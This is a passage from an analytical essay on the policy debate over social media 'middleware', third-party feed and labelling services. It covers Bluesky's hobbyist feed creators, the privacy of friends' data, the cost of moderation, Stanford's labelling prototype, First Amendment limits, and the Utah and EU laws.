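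The researchers interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and found that the system depends on unpaid hobbyists. The creator of one of the largest news feeds earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 from advertisements in a year and gave about half of it away. One developer, whose tool hosts thousands of feeds, had about 150 donors and had once received a $1,000 grant from Bluesky. Donations covered most of the server costs until the network grew around the US elections. Another creator doubted that simple feeds could make money, because people would build the same feed without advertisements.

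This evidence supports Maréchal's doubt that users would pay. It does not test Fukuyama's revenue sharing, because Bluesky's feed creators had no legal claim to a share of revenue. The hobbyists' example also suggests an answer to Maréchal's worry about incentives, since someone who earns nothing from a feed has no financial reason to make it addictive. One hobbyist told the researchers, "I'm not trying to optimize for growth." But Hallinan and colleagues warned that community support for such work is notoriously hard to expand, and that a conventional market would need much better ways to make money.

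As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, a personalised feed called For You became the most liked on Bluesky. Personalisation works better with data about what users do, and Bluesky had recently begun giving feed creators the detailed interaction data it uses for its own Discover feed. One creator said this made "real recommendation work" possible. The most popular middleware may therefore depend on the kind of data Maréchal wanted companies to stop collecting.

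### Rules for a middleware market

Singh (2025), in *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware*, favours the idea but argues that without new rules, a few companies would again control the market in middleware. Platforms would have to give every provider the same access to their APIs. In a ProMarket article, Singh gave the example of Block Party, an anti-harassment tool for X that went on indefinite hiatus after X put its API behind a paywall.

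Singh would also forbid platforms to offer their own recommendation algorithms. Otherwise they could make their own algorithm work more smoothly than the others, and many users would stay with it out of habit or because it was the default. The ban deals directly with the problem of defaults, but it would make the proposal more vulnerable to First Amendment objections. Keller told the October conference that these objections become much weaker if platforms can keep their own ranking and only have to make room for others.

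These two rules would create a market but might not keep it competitive, because large providers would have more data and users might tire of choosing. Bluesky already shows signs of concentration. A single tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85 per cent of all custom feeds there in 2024, according to earlier research cited by Zhou and colleagues. Singh argues from the antitrust cases against AT&T and Microsoft that even a temporary opening encourages innovation. That may be enough on economic grounds, but Fukuyama wanted a lasting limit on political power.

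Singh also warned that middleware companies might collect more data than the platforms do, to make their feeds more engaging or addictive. Maréchal made a similar point about displaced incentives. But Singh concluded that middleware and a data protection law should be introduced together, with licences and audits for the companies. Publishers and advertisers would also need the right to bargain collectively with them.

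Two other scholars took up the question at *Can Middleware Save Social Media?* (2026), a half-day meeting held in Washington on 27 March by Columbia University's Knight Institute, which works on free speech. Tyler (2026), in *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*, reported that Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts Amherst called middleware a "partial, incomplete, imperfect solution" that could still help build a case for broader reform. Zuckerman thought people might take more control of what they see if they had the chance, and cited the weekly screen-time reports on their phones as evidence.

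Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, replied that there was "a structural problem that middleware does not answer". Platforms know far more about their users than users know about them, and they exploit the difference when they decide what to show them. He thought treating the user as the solution "doubles down on the problem we have now".

Zuckerman's example is weak because receiving a screen-time report takes no effort, and the Bluesky figures suggest that few people will look for a better feed. But middleware could reduce the difference in knowledge that troubled Sylvain because, as Singh argued, to win users, competing providers would have to explain how their algorithms work. Changing the system itself would take legislation, and the Knight Institute noted that efforts in Congress to protect privacy and give users more control had repeatedly faltered. Maréchal's privacy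 law and Fukuyama's compulsory revenue sharing both face that obstacle.

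## Privacy, cost and the narrowing of the proposal

Keller wanted middleware to succeed but thought nobody yet knew how to build it. In her July essay, she listed four unsolved problems: whether outside companies could process a platform's data remotely, how everyone would get paid, who would bear the cost of judging content, and what would happen to the data of a user's friends. She claimed no expertise in the first two and spent most of the essay on the last two.

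On the technical problem she was a "cautious optimist", because Twitter was working on a model and the technologist Stephen Wolfram had told Congress that it could be done. The difficulty depends on how much of the platform's work the middleware takes over. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, a report to which Fukuyama and Keller both contributed, estimate that perhaps 500 million items are posted on X each day. A company that wanted to replace X's ranking would have to collect and index them all, then choose among them in a fraction of a second whenever someone opened the app, which few small companies could afford. Labeling or reordering only the posts X has already picked for a user is cheaper because there are far fewer to process, and researchers such as Piccardi and colleagues have done it without the platform's help, but this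 method can't restore posts that X left out.

### Friends' data

A user can let a middleware company read her own posts, but Keller asked whether the user can also let it read her cousin's. In Keller's example, the cousin shares breastfeeding pictures on Facebook with a short list of friends and, in a comment on Keller's private post, calls Covid vaccines a hoax.

Fukuyama answered that middleware would not have access to what friends share privately. The cousin could then decide for herself which companies to trust, but the filter could do nothing about her vaccine claim. It would also miss most of the feed. Keller cited a 2019 working paper by Michael Bailey and colleagues, in which the average Facebook user had 328 friends, of whom 53.9, or about 16 per cent, had public statuses. The filter might therefore miss posts from more than 80 per cent of a user's friends. The figure counts people,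 not posts, and Keller warned that good data were hard to find. Still, a competitor with access to only a fraction of the feed would struggle to offer a better service than Facebook, which had access to all of it. On Twitter, only about 13 per cent of posts were private, so a competitor would miss much less.

If middleware can see the cousin's posts, she loses control of them because of someone else's choice. Keller compared this to the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. Zuckerman and Brickman (2024) recount in *Improving Social Media with Middleware* how Aleksandr Kogan, the developer of a personality quiz, used Facebook's API to collect information on 87 million users. He passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which used it to target advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion, and Facebook sharply cut what outside developers could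 see.

Keller considered several fixes. Middleware could take data only from friends who agreed, but if it became popular, people would face constant requests from companies they had never heard of. Users could sue a provider that misused their data, but by then the data would already have spread, and the provider might be beyond the reach of the courts. Facebook could vet the providers, but that would put it in charge of its own competitors. Keller had seen no convincing technical solution. By October she had written a longer piece on the technical options, and she told the conference that technology could address part of the problem and law another part, but some trade-off between privacy and competition would remain.

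Reisman suggested there that filters could rely on anonymised metadata, such as who shares what and how fast it spreads, instead of content. According to Hendrix's transcript, Keller replied that metadata is useful for moderation but often identifies people, including people who never signed up for the service. She thought his suggestion made the problem harder.

Platforms have already used privacy and security as grounds for shutting out other companies and researchers. Power Ventures let people see their feeds from several networks in one place until Facebook sued it out of business under anti-hacking laws. Hogg and colleagues add that the litigation took nearly a decade and won Facebook very little money. In 2020, researchers at New York University built a browser extension that reported the campaign advertisements shown to consenting Facebook users. Facebook threatened to block it because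 it could also access posts by those users' friends. After Cambridge Analytica the company had good reason to be careful, but it also had an interest in keeping outsiders away, and it is hard to tell the two motives apart. Keller thought Congress could easily change the hacking laws, but users' friends would still have a reasonable objection to strangers reading their posts.

### The cost of judging posts

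Facebook had tens of thousands of people moderating posts in dozens of languages, and automated tools that were expensive to develop. Keller did not expect middleware companies to spend nearly as much. Most would handle fewer posts, but they would still have to react quickly to unexpected material, or users would have little reason to choose them over Facebook.

Her partial solution was a common database of background information, so that providers would not each have to repeat the same research. It could hold a translation of the lyrics to a risqué Brazilian pop song that had gone viral, an explanation of Kurdish militants' slang, or a note on what a Hawaiian shirt can mean on the American far right. Providers could look up a post, read the background and decide for themselves whether to rank, label or remove it.

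Nobody had built such a database, and Keller doubted that anyone could keep it complete or cleanly separate information from opinion. She worried more that it would spread the big platforms' verdicts along with the facts, so that supposedly independent filters could all reach the same conclusions. The platforms already share digital fingerprints of violent extremist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Keller told the October conference that nobody in academia or civil society knew which images and videos the fingerprints represented, or how many were mistakes.

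She also cited a discouraging precedent, the Internet Content Rating Association, which tried to move control over content from central gatekeepers to users through browser settings and outside curators. Users might subscribe to their church's list of sites to block, or block most sexual content but add a list from Planned Parenthood so they could still find health information. The project failed in the early 2000s because no one came forward to do the curating. The work was hard and thankless, and the association gave curators no way to earn money from it.

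Fukuyama told the conference that Facebook would never know enough to judge political speech in 180 countries, but that people in Turkey or Iraq could run a service for speakers of their own language. A local service would probably make better judgements and have less to cover, but it would have fewer customers to share the cost. Hogg and colleagues report that volunteer labelling teams on Bluesky have struggled with the number of requests, and that some have disbanded over disagreements.

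In his July reply, Fukuyama wrote that he did not know whether artificial intelligence would let small companies filter so much material. Piccardi and colleagues' extension, which relied on a large language model, suggests that a small team can now do at least some of this work. But if most providers rent the same few models, their judgements may converge, which was Keller's worry about the database.

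### What Fukuyama changed

Fukuyama called most of Keller's points "friendly amendments". He conceded that he did not see how a provider could act on Facebook without permission from everyone in a circle of friends, though he thought this was less of a problem on Twitter and Google.

Fukuyama also narrowed the proposal. His group now believed that only the light version, which adds labels to what the platform serves, was politically feasible. The platforms would keep removing pornography, graphic violence and incitement to crime, because this work is difficult and they have the money to do it. Middleware would handle only political content. Fukuyama admitted that political content was hard to separate from the rest when people had politicised everything from sports to mask-wearing.

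The group had also begun to pay more attention to take-downs, which the April essay treated as secondary. Fukuyama cited reports that platforms had suppressed critics of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and pro-Palestinian posts about the recent conflict in Gaza. He left open whether middleware should be able to block posts or only label them, and whether platforms should stop taking down political material and let middleware label it instead. In October he still had no firm view on blocking. He acknowledged that middleware would not help with take-downs unless something forced platforms to leave the posts up.

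These changes removed much of the original idea. With labels alone, Facebook's ranking still determines how far a post spreads, and Facebook can still remove it. A label may make readers more sceptical, but that is a small check on the power Fukuyama described in April.

At the conference, Keller sketched a bolder arrangement in which the platform removes only illegal content and passes everything else to competing services. She thought this was the most politically viable model, but the platform would remain a choke point. If Facebook made a mistake or quietly gave in to a government, every service that depended on it would lose the same posts.

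Maréchal wanted to divide the work differently, separating content moderation from recommendation. She defined moderation as setting rules, finding posts that break them and acting on those posts. This takes much specialised human labour, and she suspected it might be a natural monopoly, best left to a few large organisations under strict oversight. Recommendation relies mostly on algorithms, so she thought competition would be easier there. Her European colleagues, who spoke of "third-party recommender systems", wanted to open only recommendation to competition.

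Keller doubted that moderation and ranking could be separated in practice. A platform can demote a post instead of removing it, and a useful middleware company would probably want to do both. She is right that the boundary is blurred, since moving a post to the bottom of a long feed has much the same effect as removing it. But her account of curation costs supports Maréchal's point about labour. It also shows a weakness in the light version of middleware, which gives the expensive task of assessing individual posts to middleware companies but leaves the platform in charge of ranking, the task Maréchal thought easier to hand over.

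### The prototype

Fukuyama had promised a public demonstration by the end of 2021, and his colleague Ashish Goel, a Stanford professor of management science and engineering, gave one that November. Reisman (2021), in *Progress Toward Re-Architecting Social Media to Serve Society*, described it as a Chrome browser app for Twitter. The user chose one of several labelling services, and its labels appeared above posts in an otherwise unchanged feed. One service might mark a post as needing context, while a stricter one might label it misleading and hide the text behind a button. The prototype therefore allowed a mild form of blocking, although Fukuyama had not decided whether middleware should block.

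Fukuyama said that concerns about privacy had led the group to reduce what the filters would do. The Stanford Daily's *Want to limit digital platform power?* (2021) quotes Goel as saying, "No user data flows to the middleware." This fully protects users' private comments, but it also means the service cannot label them. It can rate only what it finds elsewhere, such as news articles and public tweets.

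Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher on the same panel, objected that the harm comes mainly from the algorithms that amplify and recommend posts. She also said that studies suggested labels were ineffective and could increase polarisation. Her first point is a serious objection to the light version. Her second now looks too pessimistic, since Cameron Martel and David Rand found in 2024 that fact-checkers' warning labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers.

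Fukuyama and Goel hoped to add ranking later. Three years on, Hogg and colleagues cited Bluesky, Block Party and Ethan Zuckerman's feed-sorting tool Gobo as examples of middleware and did not mention the Stanford prototype.

### Compelling the platforms

Maréchal asked at the October conference how anyone would make the platforms cooperate. Twitter had once let outside apps connect to its service, which could have worked as middleware, but had since stopped doing so. Fukuyama repeated that the state would have to force the platforms to cooperate, and Keller had also assumed that a law would be needed.

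The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) affects what such a law could require. Florida and Texas had tried to stop platforms from removing posts because of the views they expressed. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority of the justices indicated that platforms have a constitutional right to apply their own editorial policies to services like Facebook's news feed. Hogg and colleagues shared Keller's 2021 view that a middleware law would interfere less than the Florida and Texas laws. They warned, however, that a court might still find that it compelled speech if it made a platform advertise rival services, or host posts it did not want so that those services could use them.

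The second possibility matters most for Fukuyama's open question about take-downs. To stop Facebook from deleting criticism of Modi, a law would have to make it keep posts it wanted to remove, which is close to what Florida and Texas attempted. Some scholars think a duty to host posts could survive a constitutional challenge if the platform did not have to show them in its own feed. Until a court rules on such a law, the light version is probably safer constitutionally, partly because it does little.

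Zuckerman tried to get protection for middleware without a new law. He wanted to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a browser extension that would unfollow all of a user's friends, groups and pages on Facebook, effectively switching off the news feed. Meta had threatened to sue the British developer of an earlier version. As the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* explains, the institute sued Meta on his behalf on 1 May 2024, arguing that Section 230, best known for shielding platforms, also protects people who build tools for filtering what they see. On 22 November 2024 the judge dismissed the case because, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that had supported Zuckerman, he had not yet built the tool.

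Zuckerman may sue again, but the Knight Institute lists the case as concluded. In their article, published online in December 2025, he and Brickman wrote that they were still working on the software and that Meta had made it hard to produce. They acknowledged that even if they won, Meta could keep obstructing the tool by technical means.

When the conference met in 2021, members of the European Parliament were proposing to include middleware in the Digital Services Act. The final Act requires more transparency about algorithms and gives users more control over what they see. A companion law, the Digital Markets Act, requires the largest platforms to let users, or third parties they authorise, transfer the users' data continuously and in real time. Platforms may refuse third parties they consider untrustworthy, so Europe has partly adopted the arrangement Keller disliked, in which incumbents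 vet their competitors. Hogg and colleagues called the industry's compliance with Europe's openness rules "lackadaisical".

They reported in 2024 that two US bills, one federal and one in New York, seemed dormant. Both would have let users hand control of their feeds or settings to outside agents. The Utah Legislature then passed the *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), which from 1 July 2026 requires social media companies to build an interface through which outsiders can receive the content a user creates, if the user agrees. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

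The Act is of limited use to middleware. It covers what a user posts, but a filter needs what other people post to her. It excludes content that others have marked private and does not require companies to open up their ranking systems. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), which take effect in July 2027, add that a company need not accept any data through the interface, so the law could not require Facebook to accept an outside service's labels.

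### Newer answers on friends' data

The 2024 report grew out of a symposium that Stanford and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, held that April. Hogg and colleagues still called friends' data a thorny problem, but they described a way to avoid handing it over. The middleware company would send its software to run on Facebook's servers. The software would read the cousin's comment there and rank or label it for a relative who could already see it. The company would never receive the comment, and it would avoid the cost of copying and indexing the platform's data, which would help small companies most.

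This comes closer than any of Keller's fixes to giving the filter what it needs without exposing the cousin. But Facebook would have to run something like a cloud computing business for its competitors, and Hogg and colleagues thought platforms unlikely to invest in that unless they got a share of the profits or the law required it. Somebody would also have to check that Facebook ran its rivals' software as well as it ran its own.

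Reisman proposed a different design, summarised in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Third-Party Social Media Middleware Can Protect Contextual Privacy* (2023). Tightly controlled intermediaries would handle the data, and a wider range of filtering services would work through them. He drew on the scholar Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity", which holds that privacy depends on social norms about who shares what, with whom and for what purpose. On that view, the cousin might not mind a program sorting her comment for someone she had already shown it to, but would mind a company keeping a copy. That seems plausible, although some people would surely object to both. The intermediaries could also become choke points of the kind Keller feared.

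Zuckerman and Brickman would give users a right to retrieve everything their friends and subscriptions have made visible to them, including posts that the platform's algorithm had buried. This would close the gap that Keller found on Facebook. However, the proposal treats the user's permission as sufficient. The FTC could investigate products that harmed people, but, like the lawsuits Keller considered, an investigation might come after the data had leaked.

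Utah's legislators chose the other option in Keller's dilemma. The 2026 amendments require a company to get a friend's consent before sharing that friend's data as part of another user's record. The cousin would keep control of her posts but would also start receiving the requests that Keller predicted.
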